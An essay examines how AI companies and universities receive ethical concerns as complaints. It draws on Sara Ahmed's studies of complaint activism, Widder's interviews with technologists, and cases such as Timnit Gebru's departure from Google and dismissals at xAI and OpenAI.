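# Ethical concerns in AI work as complaints: how institutions receive complaint activism

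## Complaints, AI ethics work and the organisations where they meet

Complaint activism is the use of complaints, inside and outside formal procedures, to press an institution to change. In *No is Not a Lonely Utterance*, the feminist scholar Sara Ahmed (2025) describes it through the stories of people who complained about harassment and discrimination, most of them in universities. In *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, David Gray Widder (2024) draws on Ahmed's earlier research to suggest that organisations may also hear a concern about the ethics of an AI system as a complaint. If they do, a worker who meant to discuss a product can end up in a dispute about procedure, proof and their own conduct.

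In late 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical Artificial Intelligence team, had written a paper with colleagues about the environmental impact and biases of ever larger language models, the kind of system that now runs chatbots. Her account of what followed is in an email that appears in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Policy and public-relations staff had known about the paper since before she wrote it, and more than thirty researchers had a draft. Then she was called to a meeting at about two and a half hours' notice, and her manager's manager told her to retract the paper by the following week. When she asked what was wrong with it, she learned that her manager could read the feedback to her from a "privileged and confidential" document to human resources, but that she would not be told who had written it. By her account,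 the response to a research paper that accused no colleague of anything came through the department that handles grievances.

Gebru wrote about this to an internal mailing list for women and allies, advising her colleagues to stop writing documents and to look for pressure from outside. Within days she no longer worked at Google. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, gave staff a different account. He said that reviewers had been given one day instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He said Gebru had then set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone he had consulted, and that Google had accepted her resignation. Gebru disputed his account of the resignation. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported her statement that she had asked to negotiate a leaving date after her holiday,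 and that she lost access to her work email before she got back.

Any journal referee might raise Dean's objection about missing research, and referees are often anonymous too. But referees normally put their objections in writing and let authors respond. Gebru says she did respond, at length, and then received a second order to retract.

### What counts as a complaint

The word "complaint" has several senses, and people shift between them. A complaint can be a formal allegation, submitted on the right form, that starts a procedure. It can also be an expression of grief or pain, or a bodily ailment, usually a minor one. Ahmed adds protest, in which complaining is a way to say no to an existing state of affairs. Customers complain too, and the oldest known written complaint, on a clay tablet from about 1750 BCE, is about the quality of a delivery of copper. The broadest sense, an expression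 that something is wrong, includes all of these, whether or not anyone fills in a form.

"You can have a complaint without making one," Ahmed writes. Early in her career she sat through a university committee meeting in which the chair and the secretary traded sexual innuendo, and she did not object. Software engineers do similar things. One respondent to a survey by Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, had orders to build a system for getting past spam filters, thought it wrong, and deliberately built it badly. His employer could have learned of the objection only from the quality of the code. (The reverse happens too. A woman who answers "Miss or Mrs?" with "Ms" may find that she has complained without meaning to.)

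Filing a complaint creates a record with a date and a recipient, and often an obligation to reply. An organisation that counts only these records will miss staff who have a complaint but never file it, and so will underestimate how many are worried. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software practitioners, gives some idea of how large that group is. Among respondents who saw ethical issues in their own software, 23 of 122 rarely or never gave their views on such issues to more senior colleagues, and about a quarter rarely or never felt able to intervene.

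### Who does AI ethics work

AI ethics work means finding and reducing the harms of AI systems, including by raising concerns about them. In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, Green (2021) traces the growth of this young occupation to public anger at technology companies in the later 2010s, after scandals over election disinformation, military contracts and biased algorithms. He cites an analysis of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, of which two dated from 2014 and sixteen from 2018. Microsoft, Google, Facebook and others set up ethics teams or advisory boards to go with their principles.

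The people on those teams are the most visible AI ethics workers. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom focused on responsible AI. Some belonged to dedicated responsible-AI teams and others to "trust and safety" or "civic integrity" groups, and their job titles ranged from researcher to programme manager. They typically tested whether a model worked equally well for different groups of people, then tried to persuade product teams to act on the results. Persuasion was a large part of the job because most of these workers could recommend changes but not order them.

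Other people do ethics work because a release requires it. Before a company ships a model, an engineer may have to complete an ethics questionnaire or a model card, a short standard document that lists the model's intended uses, test results and limits. Widder found that engineers often regarded this paperwork as a chore. Gebru helped propose model cards, and Google advertised them on its blog. Widder could find no similar post about Gebru's later paper on language models, which questioned whether the company should keep building bigger ones.

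Researchers like Gebru express their concerns as research findings. She was already known for a 2018 study showing that facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women as much as 35% of the time and made almost no errors on white men. When a researcher works inside a company, whether a concern succeeds depends on permission to publish.

Workers with no ethics duties also raise objections. Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 of them, without defining "ethical concern" for them. Military uses came up most (17 respondents), followed by privacy, advertising and surveillance. The concerns ranged from a bug to whether the company should exist. Respondents volunteered because they had a concern to report, so the study cannot measure how common such concerns are, but it does show that many come from workers outside ethics teams.

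Companies keep reorganising this work. Microsoft broke up a central ethics team and said it had moved the staff into product groups, and an intern told Ali and colleagues that his team had had three different bosses in three months. In a more recent arrangement, a governance team writes procedures that everyone else is supposed to follow. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) follows one such team. Developers largely ignored its templates, workflows and training modules for responsible AI (RAI). One said she would use the assessment templates only if somebody made her. When asked about possible concerns after several project meetings, a data scientist immediately said there were none.

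That result is awkward for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), a study of practitioners' experience with AI bias, which recommends explicit processes instead of relying on the moral resolve of isolated individuals. The governance team had explicit processes but seems to have lacked the authority to make anyone use them. Without that authority, the work depends again on whoever cares enough to speak up.

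### Where a concern can go, and who decides

The nearest route for a complaint is a manager. In the companies that Ali and colleagues studied, product managers controlled the time and money needed for any fix, and they were working to launch dates. Widder and colleagues describe an engineer who was told to add location tracking to a workplace app that most workers installed on their own phones. He proposed that tracking turn off automatically away from the work site. His manager agreed that privacy was a problem but rejected the fix as too much work.

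In contract work the client may decide instead. Another engineer in the same study, who had lost belongings in a flood himself, objected to a feature that rounded the coordinates of houses, because the error would have denied some owners insurance. He suggested adding a third answer, "maybe", for properties on the boundary. The client told him that she did not care. Although nobody had filed a complaint, the conversation then moved from the coordinates to his behaviour. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him if he did not do the work, and he quit.

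Senior employees can face the same problem. Devin Kim joined Elon Musk's company xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) describes his lawsuit, in which he says he "repeatedly complained" about the company's neglect of safety in its chatbot, Grok. According to the suit, his supervisor, a co-founder of xAI, rejected the safeguards he wanted and fired him in September 2025, just before he was to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. These are Kim's allegations, and xAI had not responded to them when the article appeared.

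Review boards and ethics teams often have less power than their names imply, even though they look like the most suitable route for a concern about a product. Green notes that corporate ethics boards have lacked the authority to veto projects. Timing weakens them further. Reviewers told Ali and colleagues that product teams often came to them after training a model and shortly before launch, when a large change would mean missing the launch date. Reviewers who were involved at the design stage had better experiences.

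Human resources handles employee conduct, discipline and grievances. Its staff can decide whether one employee broke a policy in dealing with another, but they cannot judge whether a language model is biased. They are therefore likely to treat a concern about AI as a question about how somebody behaved. Many large employers also run a hotline, a telephone line or web form that usually accepts anonymous reports. Compliance officers or lawyers read the reports and decide whether to investigate.

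All these routes leave the decision with the organisation the concern is about. Ahmed points out that this difficulty led Sweden to create the first ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints against public bodies. Most complaints never reach an ombudsman.

Workers can also take a complaint outside the organisation, to regulators, courts or the press. A regulator decides whether the matter falls within its legal powers, and a journalist decides whether it is news. Going to them is often whistleblowing, in which someone inside an organisation reports wrongdoing there to a person or body able to act on it, bypassing their managers if necessary. Reports through an internal hotline can also count. The law protects only some of these reports. An ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that he had left a company because he could see himself having to become the whistleblower if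 a fault surfaced near a launch, and he had found no protections in place. One of the engineers in Widder and colleagues' study gathered documents about a project, intending to go to the FBI, but ultimately did not.

Employers decide whether an employee who speaks outside the company has broken their rules. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said that it had fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) reports that the company's reason involved their work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI, and that all three had been posting regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks. In *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR that the researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken. The company disputes this.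 The timing doesn't show which account is right, because a company can have a genuine confidentiality rule and also enforce it most eagerly against employees who criticise it.

### From universities to AI companies

Ahmed came to the subject through her students, who had complained about sexual harassment at the university where she taught. She resigned in 2016, writing that the university had failed to address harassment as an institutional problem. As she began to publish what complainers had told her, people from other kinds of workplaces said the same things had happened to them.

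Widder interviewed 75 technologists between early 2021 and late 2023, most of them employees of companies ranging from startups to multinationals. He borrows from Ahmed's work on complaints because ethical concerns about AI often oppose a product already under way or a business goal behind it, so raising one "may be seen as a complaint". He also adopts her claim that no one will act on a complaint unless it fits the institution's own logic, meaning its shared assumptions about what counts as a goal, a reason and evidence. He acknowledges that she was writing about harassment in universities.

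A student who reports harassment usually describes what a particular person did to her, and that person has a right to answer. The engineer with the rounded coordinates raised a concern about software on behalf of strangers and accused nobody. An AI company therefore has less excuse than a university for secrecy and strict procedure when it receives this kind of concern, and if it reacts as though someone had been accused, that reaction needs explaining. But a claim about what a model will do to strangers can also be mistaken in ways that the person making it may be badly placed to see. A manager who asks for evidence may be stalling or may want to know whether the claim is true, and an interview with the disappointed worker will not always reveal which.

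## Sara Ahmed's study of complaints and complaint activism

Ahmed's account of complaint rests largely on interviews of this kind, with people who had been disappointed by complaining. Her background is in philosophy and literature, and she did not train as an interviewer. She told Lacey, in *Can’t complain?*, that she turned to empirical research after helping to write a university's policy on racial equality. The university then cited the policy as evidence that it had achieved racial equality.

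### From a race equality policy to a harassment complaint

In about 2000, a change in the law was about to require British public bodies to have a race equality policy and an action plan. Sara Ahmed, the new co-director of the Institute for Women's Studies at Lancaster University, was usually the only person of colour in the meetings about the university's policy. At one meeting, a dean said that racism was "too difficult to deal with". Ahmed said nothing at the time, but later emailed the dean to argue that racism survives partly because people treat it as too difficult. The dean put her on the group that would write the policy. The group used the document to criticise racism at Lancaster. Ahmed told The Paris Review, in *You Pose a Problem*, that the university then used it as evidence of how good it was at race equality.

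Around the same time, a colleague in the management school, Elaine Swan, won funding to study diversity in further education. Ahmed joined her mainly because the institute needed the money. They studied diversity practitioners, usually administrators whose job is to make an institution more inclusive. "You end up doing the document and not doing the doing," one practitioner told Ahmed. Another compared the job to banging your head on a wall. Ahmed noticed that people hired to change an institution had gathered a lot of evidence about how it avoided changing, and she later said the same of people who complain.

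In July 2013, when Ahmed was teaching at Goldsmiths, University of London, a colleague told her that academics in another department were sexually harassing students, and that one had assaulted a student on a bus in front of staff and other students. Ahmed passed this on, and an administrator replied that an inquiry was already under way. The inquiry did not find enough evidence. In November the students, who had pooled their experiences in a collective complaint, asked to meet a feminist academic about what to do next.

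Ahmed has never filed a formal complaint, but she supported this one until she resigned. By then, as Ahmed (2016) explained in *Speaking Out*, she knew of six enquiries into four members of staff. She objected that the enquiries had never led to a wider investigation and that confidentiality clauses had left no public record of the cases, but she did not accuse the college of doing nothing. She also acknowledged that she had needed material resources and security to resign.

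### The interviews and the two books

The study that followed, Ahmed's *Complaint!* (2021), draws on 40 interviews and 18 written accounts. The interviewees were students, academics, researchers and administrators who had been involved in formal complaints about harassment, bullying, discrimination or working conditions at universities. Gunaydin, in *Can't Complain*, says the interviews took twenty months. Nguyen (2022), in *Book Review*, notes that Ahmed included people who had withdrawn their complaints. This was sensible because a study of only completed cases would miss the people the procedure had discouraged.

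Ahmed began the project before she left Goldsmiths, but leaving changed who would talk to her. She told The Paris Review that people sought her out and felt that speaking to her was not speaking to the institution. This probably made them more candid, but her departure also skewed the sample, because people whose complaints were settled quickly and fairly had little reason to seek out a professor who had quit over complaints.

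The book therefore provides no basis for estimating how many complaints fail. Ahmed calls it a phenomenology of the institution, a description of how the institution appears to people who come up against it. She pays close attention to their words. Doors, for example, came up so often in the interviews that she organised much of the book around them. She asks who can open them, what happens behind them, and why the same door seems open to one person and shut to another.

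*No is Not a Lonely Utterance* retells many of these stories for a wider readership, alongside others that became public through courts, whistleblowers and journalists. One is Susan Fowler's 2017 blog post about sexual harassment at Uber, which brought her thousands of messages from people with similar experiences. In *Extract*, Ahmed (2025) says she removed some stories because publishing them could have exposed people to defamation claims.

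The new book opens with Grenfell Tower, the London block of flats where a fire killed 72 people in June 2017. Residents had formed the Grenfell Action Group after their separate complaints about fire safety were getting no results. One resident, Edward Daffarn, complained seven times and gained a reputation as a troublemaker. The residents complained about a building, which an inspector could have examined, so their complaints are closer to an engineer's warning about a product than most of the university complaints are.

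"Behind many disasters are unheard complaints," Ahmed writes. That is true, but there must also be unheard complaints behind a great many buildings that never caught fire. A disaster picks out the complaints that were right. It tells us that ignoring complaints can be lethal, and much less about how a manager with a hundred of them should have known which to act on first. (Looking into all seven of Daffarn's would have been a start.)

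### What people gain by complaining

Ahmed's 2021 lecture *Complaint as Feminist Pedagogy* starts from the claim that complaining teaches people how an institution works. For example, a lecturer who came back from long-term sick leave and needed more time for her work found four channels of complaint running at once, through emails, phone calls, occupational health and her union, and none of the people involved seemed to be talking to each other. A flow chart of the complaints procedure would not have shown her this.

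In another case, a master's student wanted to write her essays on gender and race, and her professor told her, with a lot of swearing, that she would fail. When she raised it, she learned that similar complaints came in every year. A lecturer also warned her to be careful because the professor was "an important man". Ahmed points out that the lecturer was junior and would need the professor's support to be promoted. Ahmed is inferring the lecturer's motive, but if she is right, an ordinary wish to get on at work is enough to stop a complaint, without a conspiracy or an order to protect the professor.

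Complaints also leave records, most of which sit in filing cabinets. One student spoke of a "complaint graveyard". But a complaint that failed years ago can help someone who complains later show that the problem is old.

The records matter partly because they connect people who would otherwise think they were alone. In *The Complainer as Carceral Feminist*, Ahmed (2022) describes a student who said that a lecturer had seduced her. The student talked to another woman and found that he had seduced that woman too, and the number eventually reached ten. Complaint procedures tend to make such discoveries harder because institutions ask for confidentiality and handle complaints one at a time. A woman Ahmed calls Viola learned only from her union that other people had made complaints like hers.

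Ahmed concludes that people who know how an institution works, hold records of what it has done and have found each other can press it to change. Their efforts are most likely to fail after they have found each other, when they try to get something changed. The ten women had knowledge and numbers, but the university did not uphold their complaint, and the lecturer returned to his post with minor adjustments to his supervision of students.

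### Complaint activism in practice

Ahmed therefore treats formal procedures as only one part of complaint activism. In the 2021 lecture, she describes this activism as "finding different ways to express our complaints" and lists walls, committees, classrooms, dissertations and streets as places to do it.

Ahmed's fullest example is a queer feminist student who, with others, put up posters about gendered discrimination and recited poems about it. The student also joined the internal complaints committee as student representative. When a professor made offensive remarks in class, the student challenged him, refused to leave the room and planned to complain, but he complained first. The student had to apologise, carried on complaining, and drew more complaints in return. By the final year the student had no energy left to complain and turned the material into a dissertation instead. Ahmed clearly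 admires this inventive campaign, but she reports persistence and exhaustion, with no change in how the university behaved.

In another case, a disabled student was making no progress with a complaint that her university had failed to make reasonable adjustments for her. Then the students' union fax machine received a pile of old documents about students who had had to leave, including a handwritten letter from a former student with cancer who had been trying to finish a degree part-time. Nobody knew who had sent them, but the student guessed that it was a secretary doing "their own little bit of direct action". She later used what she had learned to complain about other organisations that failed to make adjustments.

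The leak shows how a record can outlast the complaint that produced it. It also raises a problem of consent that Ahmed passes over quickly. As far as anyone knows, the secretary gave out a sick student's private letter without asking the student. Even if the secretary did the right thing, a university has understandable reasons for prohibiting such disclosures.

Ahmed's best evidence that complaints can change something comes from outside universities. The Race Relations Act 1965, Britain's first law against racial discrimination, covered public places but not housing or employment. In 1966 the Campaign Against Racial Discrimination (CARD) set out to generate complaints to the new Race Relations Board, knowing that the Board would have to reject many of them. The Institute of Race Relations' *The Race Relations Act 1965* describes a Complaints and Testing Committee and a summer project in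 which black and white students tested how employers treated them at factory gates. According to Inside Housing's *60 years on*, a black or Asian student and a white student would each apply for the same kind of job, credit or housing, and CARD would see who got it.

By 31 March 1967 the Board had received 309 complaints, of which only 85 fell within the Act. Ahmed says CARD submitted hundreds of complaints, while Inside Housing puts the number at more than 150, 90% of them outside the law. In April 1967 CARD published a report on 43 alleged cases, and NZPA-Reuter's *Fighting Colour Bar In U.K* reported CARD's demand that Parliament give the Board wider powers. Parliament did so the following year in the Race Relations Act 1968. According to Gender Equalities at 50's *1968 Race Relations Act*, the new Act outlawed direct discrimination in employment and housing and let the Board investigate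 even where nobody had complained.

In this campaign a rejected complaint was still useful, because each rejection added to the count of cases the law failed to cover. The Board itself also pressed for change by asking for a wider remit and commissioning research on discrimination, which came out in 1967. In Ahmed's university stories, by contrast, the people receiving the complaints mostly wanted them to go away. CARD also had paired tests, which are harder to dismiss than one applicant's word. Its success suggests that filing many complaints works best when somebody counts them and a body above the recipient can change the rules.

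### Complaint collectives and the feminist ear

A complaint collective is a group formed to share the work, risk and knowledge of complaining. The Goldsmiths students became one. They started with an anonymous joint report on their department, but the college wanted individual complaints from named people. Five of the students, Leila Whitley, Tiffany Page, Alice Corble, Heidi Hasbrouck and Chryssa Sdrolia, put their names to a chapter about the collective in *Complaint!*.

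Students who depend on their professors for references have good reason to stay anonymous. But someone accused of assault cannot answer the accusation unless he knows which incident it refers to and when it allegedly happened.

Ahmed told Lacey that collectives form because an institution will respond harshly to a complaint that threatens its reputation or its most valued staff. Members can withstand that pressure better together, and can act as witnesses for one another when it happens in private. They can also do things that no procedure provides for, such as direct action, and talk to each other instead of always addressing the institution. At Ateneo de Manila University in the Philippines, a coalition called Time's Up Ateneo marked the third anniversary of a protest against sexual violence by handing out postcards and inviting people to write to survivors.

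The members of a collective in Ahmed's sense need not meet. The student with the faxed documents had an ally in the letter's author, whom she would never know. The idea is attractive and may console people whose complaints have gone nowhere, but it stretches the word "collective", because an ally known only through an old file cannot share the risk of complaining.

Ahmed calls the listening that holds a collective together a "feminist ear". She first used the phrase about a 2012 screening of the film *A Question of Silence*. In one scene, a secretary makes a point in a meeting and the men ignore her, then congratulate a man who makes the same point. The audience groaned loudly because they had heard what the men in the film had not. Ahmed now uses the term for the task of listening to complaints, including moans, sighs and other sounds that people usually dismiss. If somebody keeps making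 the same complaint, the listener considers whether the same thing keeps happening before deciding that the person is stuck.

At Goldsmiths this mostly meant being available. So many students came to Ahmed's office that one student worried it had become "an emergency drop-in centre". Ahmed had no special training, and thinks they came because she had said she would listen and they had nowhere else to go. Listening of this kind is a good way to discover that a problem exists, but it does not establish what happened, so an investigator would need to do more.

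### The missing side

Ahmed acknowledges that she tells these stories from the complainer's point of view. The accused and the officials who handled the cases would no doubt tell some of them differently. She replies that institutions already have plenty of ways to publish their own account, while complaints are missing data because they are kept confidential. This explains why better evidence is scarce but doesn't provide any.

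Goldsmiths is the only institution whose side is partly on record. Goldsmiths (2016) said in its *Statement on Sexual Harassment* that all complaints were "fully investigated", and pointed to its equality strategy and to a national conference on sexual harassment that it had supported and hosted. According to the Goldsmiths Students’ Union's *CARE Project Timeline*, students had organised that conference independently. Both accounts can be true, but the statement fits a worry that Ahmed (2016) raised in *Resignation is a Feminist Issue* that an institution may use the work of exposing a problem as evidence that it has no problem.

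Goldsmiths later published a fuller page, *Sexual Harassment*, which confirmed "inappropriate behaviour" in the past. The college said it was not discussing cases because details could identify witnesses who had asked for anonymity, and publicity might deter others from reporting. Ahmed accepts that there is some truth in this, but says that universities also misuse confidentiality to keep secrets. A rule that protects a witness can also hide how many others came forward before her.

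In The Guardian's *How one UK university confronted its sexual harassment problem* (2017), Goldsmiths came closer to Ahmed's view. The newspaper had found that the college paid almost £200,000 in compensation over six years and that non-disclosure agreements covered the details. Elisabeth Hill, a deputy warden, now called such agreements counterproductive and said she was grateful to Ahmed and other campaigners. Complainants no longer had to sit in the same room as the accused at a formal hearing. Heads of department had typically investigated complaints, but investigators could now have no previous involvement with either party.

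This is good corroboration of Ahmed's account of the case she knew best. It also makes her picture less bleak, because an institution that had resisted complaints for years did change its procedures, though only after a public resignation and press coverage. In 2017 it was too early to know whether the new procedures worked.

The main support for the other cases is that so many readers recognise them. Nguyen repeatedly interrupts her review to describe her own departures from university departments. Ifill (2022), in *Booknote*, came to the book exhausted by her experience as a first-generation Black woman researcher. When strangers at different universities describe the same sequence of warnings, delays and isolation, Ahmed is unlikely to have invented the pattern. But people who have had no trouble with complaints are less likely to read a book about them, so recognition cannot show how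 common the pattern is. Nguyen also distrusts the book's popularity a little. After a harassment scandal at Harvard, she saw scholars circulating Ahmed's work and wondered whether powerful academics could now cite it instead of changing anything.

### Police, customers and strikes

Some of Ahmed's critics on the left dislike complaint procedures in principle. They call people who use these procedures "carceral feminists", a term for feminists who rely on police and prisons, and liken a formal complaint to calling the police. Ahmed herself has been called one for supporting the Goldsmiths students.

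Ahmed replies that a university complaint sends nobody to prison, and that most of the people she interviewed wanted the conduct to stop, not to punish anyone. She borrows the writer Mariame Kaba's distinction between punishment, which means inflicting cruelty and suffering, and consequences, such as a powerful person losing a job for misusing power. The lecturer with the ten complainants called sex with students "a perk of the job", and Ahmed argues that somebody who thinks this way will experience any limit on it as a punishment.

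The distinction is useful for understanding motives, but less so for someone who has been falsely accused, because losing a career will feel much the same whatever it is called. Calling dismissal a consequence does not reduce the need for evidence or for a hearing where the accused can respond.

Critics often suggest gentler methods, such as mediation or restorative justice, in which the people involved try to repair the harm together. Ahmed objects that institutions treat abuse as if it were a conflict, though she does not reject mediation for conflicts. A dean told one student to have "a cup of tea" with the professor who had assaulted her. A university offered an academic a session in a hotel with a negotiator and the head of department she had accused of bullying. Yet Vicki Baars, the manager who led the review at Goldsmiths, saw the old "formal-process-or-nothing approach" as a fault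 and wanted to deal with problems before they became formal complaints. Informal help is probably an improvement when the complainer can choose it and can still make a formal complaint afterwards, but officials chose it for the students in Ahmed's stories.

Critics also call complaining "neoliberal", saying that the student is behaving like a dissatisfied customer or giving managers something to use against radical academics. One student replied that perhaps she was "a person who doesn't want to be abused". Ahmed shares the worry about managers, but says that they can misuse favourable data too, and that harassment continues if the worry stops people from complaining.

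A harsher review, Spectre's *Feminist Horror Scripts* (2022), argues that *Complaint!* condemns official channels and then sends its readers back into them. It recommends unions and strikes, which can force an employer to act, and it goes through what the Goldsmiths collective achieved. The process took years, several members left academia, and the college quietly changed a policy that had condoned relationships between teachers and students. By the review's account, no harasser was ever held to account. (Ahmed's 2016 post does mention one person who left after two enquiries, though leaving is not the same as being held to account.)

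This is a fair challenge to any hope that complaints alone will change an institution. It is less fair as a challenge to Ahmed's definition of complaint activism, which already includes protest and direct action, and the 2025 book separates complaints that enter the official system from those that begin elsewhere. Complainants cannot always rely on unions either. In one of Ahmed's cases, the man facing multiple complaints, including allegations of rape, had a leading role in the national union. Nearly seventy colleagues, some of them feminists, came forward to support him without having heard from the students.

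### When complaints serve the powerful

People with power complain too. Ahmed says that those who are more valued have less need to complain, but that their complaints may count for more. She accepts that the figure of "Karen", the entitled white woman who demands to see the manager, describes something real. She also says that people are using complaints against those who protest about the war in Gaza.

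Complaints can also backfire on the people who make them. Members of one department complained informally to human resources that their head, a lesbian, was a bully. Ahmed presents this as an example of how colleagues can see a minority in a senior post as "pushy" just for being there. That may be what happened, but heads of department, including those from minorities, do sometimes bully people. Gunaydin, who generally admires the book, is reluctant to take every complaint from such a manager at face value.

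Gunaydin distinguishes people who sacrifice something by complaining from people who use complaints as a shield, but concedes there is no obvious way to tell them apart. She considers identity a poor guide because she knows of men of colour who describe all criticism of themselves as racism. She prefers to look at who has power over whom, starting with management at the top. This works well enough when a student complains about a professor, but less well between two colleagues of equal rank or when both sides say the institution favours the other.

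The second difficulty concerns campaigners who call themselves "gender critical" and oppose some claims made for trans rights. They have taken employers to tribunals, and they too describe themselves as a minority that institutions punish for speaking out. Ahmed, who speaks against them as an ally of trans people, thinks they have succeeded partly because tribunals and other legal mechanisms protect conservative ideas about sex. Her opponents would reject that explanation. Both sides can use the techniques of complaint activism, so deciding which side is right requires arguing about sex, gender and rights. Ahmed acknowledges in the 2025 book that people can use complaint activism against minorities, and she says that complaining is not always right.

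Ahmed was able to check one case by speaking to the students involved. A man of colour had left his university post after complaints, and his supporters blamed a single white student who disliked how he expressed himself. Ahmed learned that a group had complained, that it included students of colour, and that the complaints were about Islamophobia and racial harassment as well as sexual harassment and bullying. The supporters' story was plausible, and it fitted a pattern that Ahmed agrees exists. She could correct it because the students were willing to talk to her, which a confidentiality rule might well have prevented.

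## Why an ethical concern in AI work is often heard as a complaint

Most of the people Ahmed interviewed knew they were complaining, but someone who asks whether a model will harm its users may think they are asking an ordinary question about the product. Listeners may still hear a complaint because, as Ahmed points out, they often take a request for change as negative or mean-spirited. In AI work this can happen even if nobody starts out hostile to ethics.

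### How a concern becomes a complaint

A team has a product to build and a deadline to meet. In the survey behind *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, a majority of the 180 respondents said quality was their employer's main consideration when developing features, but 22 named release deadlines, and 14 of those 22 said this interfered with attention to ethical issues. At the organisation in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, a data scientist filling in a design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation, though not necessarily because she had anything against fairness. She completed only the part about data sources, which helped with her immediate task.

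Raising an ethical concern means asking a team for time. Somebody has to look into even a mild concern, and a more serious one may mean redesigning or dropping the product. Widder and colleagues interviewed an engineer who worked on fraud prevention at a payday lender. He had no objection to preventing fraud, but he objected to payday lending itself. He said this was "not really a concern you can raise", since he realised that raising it amounted to asking the founders to shut down.

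Colleagues then hear the concern as opposition. Ahmed remembers a teacher who cancelled a sports class because she thought some pupils were being disruptive, and sent everyone to the library to write essays about sport. The other pupils were annoyed with the suspected troublemakers, not with the teacher. A product team that misses its launch because of a reviewer's question can easily blame the reviewer in the same way. The question may also sound like a judgement on people who have spent months building the product. One respondent to the survey by Widder and colleagues was wary of ethical discussions at work because they did not want to judge colleagues or be judged by them.

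Finally, listeners attribute the opposition to the speaker's character. Ahmed's "killjoy" is someone who gets blamed for unhappiness that she has only pointed out. When Ahmed objected to her father's sexist remarks at family meals, she would hear, "Sara, another dinner ruined!" She treats the complainer as closely related to the killjoy, because both words turn a problem into a character trait, as if people complain because they are complainers. In *Complaint!* she wrote that "to become a complainer is to become the location of a problem", a line that Widder quotes. For example, an academic who used a wheelchair told Ahmed that she had to keep pointing out that her university was booking rooms she could not get into. Because nobody else spoke up, the university's access problems were treated as hers.

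Listeners can easily attribute an objection to the speaker's identity. The same lecture describes a PhD student from a Muslim background who objected when a lecturer wrote to her from a private email account and suggested meeting in the evening. He replied that this was how his department did things and that her religion "might be a problem". Because he attributed the objection to her religion, he did not have to consider whether his email was appropriate.

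Ahmed writes that "to be heard as complaining is not to be heard." This fits the lecturer, who was too busy explaining the student to consider her point, but it is too strong as a general rule. Ahmed herself says that companies can treat customers' complaints as useful feedback. An engineer in Widder and colleagues' study believed that a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients. He refused to do it and told his manager to write him up or fire him. Management almost certainly knew he was opposing them, but they still reconsidered whether the update was necessary.

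The evidence that listeners blame a speaker's character or identity also comes mostly from universities. In the closest case from Widder's interviews, a woman of colour asked for more skin tones in a virtual-reality product and worried that her colleagues would attribute the request to her identity. They told her that nobody had asked for the change. She may have been right about how they saw the request, but her interview alone is not enough to confirm it.

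Many concerns also fail without annoying anyone. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* reports about 22 hours of observation at one organisation. Responsible AI came up only once, in passing, in the project meetings to which teams invited governance staff. The researchers later gave practitioners fictional stories about severe and surprising harms from systems like their own. In one, repair-scheduling software neglects a lift because only one disabled employee uses it. In a test with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read plainer ones. This suggests that much of the indifference came from practitioners not seeing how responsible AI applied to their own work, which is easier to fix than hostility. However, they may have less time to think about harms in the week before a release than they did in the study.

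### The low status of ethics work

Widder suggests that technical colleagues might also resent an ethical concern because they do not regard ethics as real work. He interviewed 75 researchers, developers, open-source contributors and activists on four continents, all remotely and most for about an hour. Fifty-seven identified as men, 13 as women and four as non-binary, and one declined to answer. He chose participants for the variety of their situations and found others through earlier participants. He had no fixed list of questions but often asked which work excited people and which felt like a chore.

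The most common chore was the release paperwork, including the ethics questionnaires and model cards. One person described each step as a potential "trap". Another called it "light work". A machine learning engineer with a master's degree, the only woman on her team, once worked out the release steps for one product, and her teammates gave her the job every time after that. They said she already knew how to do it. Widder connects her assignment with a long history of women doing the less valued work in technical groups. Both explanations may be right, since a team can give a dull job to whoever did it last, without thinking about gender, and still leave it permanently with the only woman.

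Another participant belonged to a community that makes realistic deepfakes, which are synthetic images or videos of real people. When Widder asked whether the community had ever discussed ethics, the participant said he didn't think so, and that members mostly shared technical information about models. He compared the craft to nineteenth-century photography, in which a technician had to carry plates around and get every setting right. This is only one man's account of what others discussed, but it shows how completely someone can separate doing technical work well from asking what the work is for.

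The anthropologist Diana Forsythe noticed a similar separation when she studied AI laboratories before her death in 1997. The researchers reserved the word "work" for building systems. They did not count meetings, grant applications, or the interviews in which they collected experts' knowledge for those systems. They also did not count the women employed as secretaries and administrators as members of "the lab". Forsythe thought this habit harmed the technology too. In her account, developers of medical AI who left out social knowledge built systems that were of little use for diagnosis.

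If colleagues see building as the work, they may see a discussion of ethics as an interruption, and a person who insists on it as keeping everyone else from their jobs. This would explain how low status helps turn a concern into a complaint, although Widder's interviews cannot show whether colleagues think this way in meetings. Engineers who dislike an ethics form do not necessarily dislike ethics. They grumble about most paperwork, and one who cares a great deal about a model's harms may resent a questionnaire because it does so little about them. It would help to know whether engineers dislike security forms just as much.

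Conditions have also changed since some of these interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. In the earlier studies, responsible AI usually depended on individual advocates who improvised. Studies from 2023 onwards describe specialised jobs and established procedures for testing fairness, and in some companies good documentation now counts towards employees' performance targets. One researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and the practitioners thought people had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

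Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give this work a lower priority than other AI development. That figure doesn't show how many companies do this, and researchers who look for obstacles tend to find some. Still, a company can create a job in responsible AI and then give that person's work little priority.

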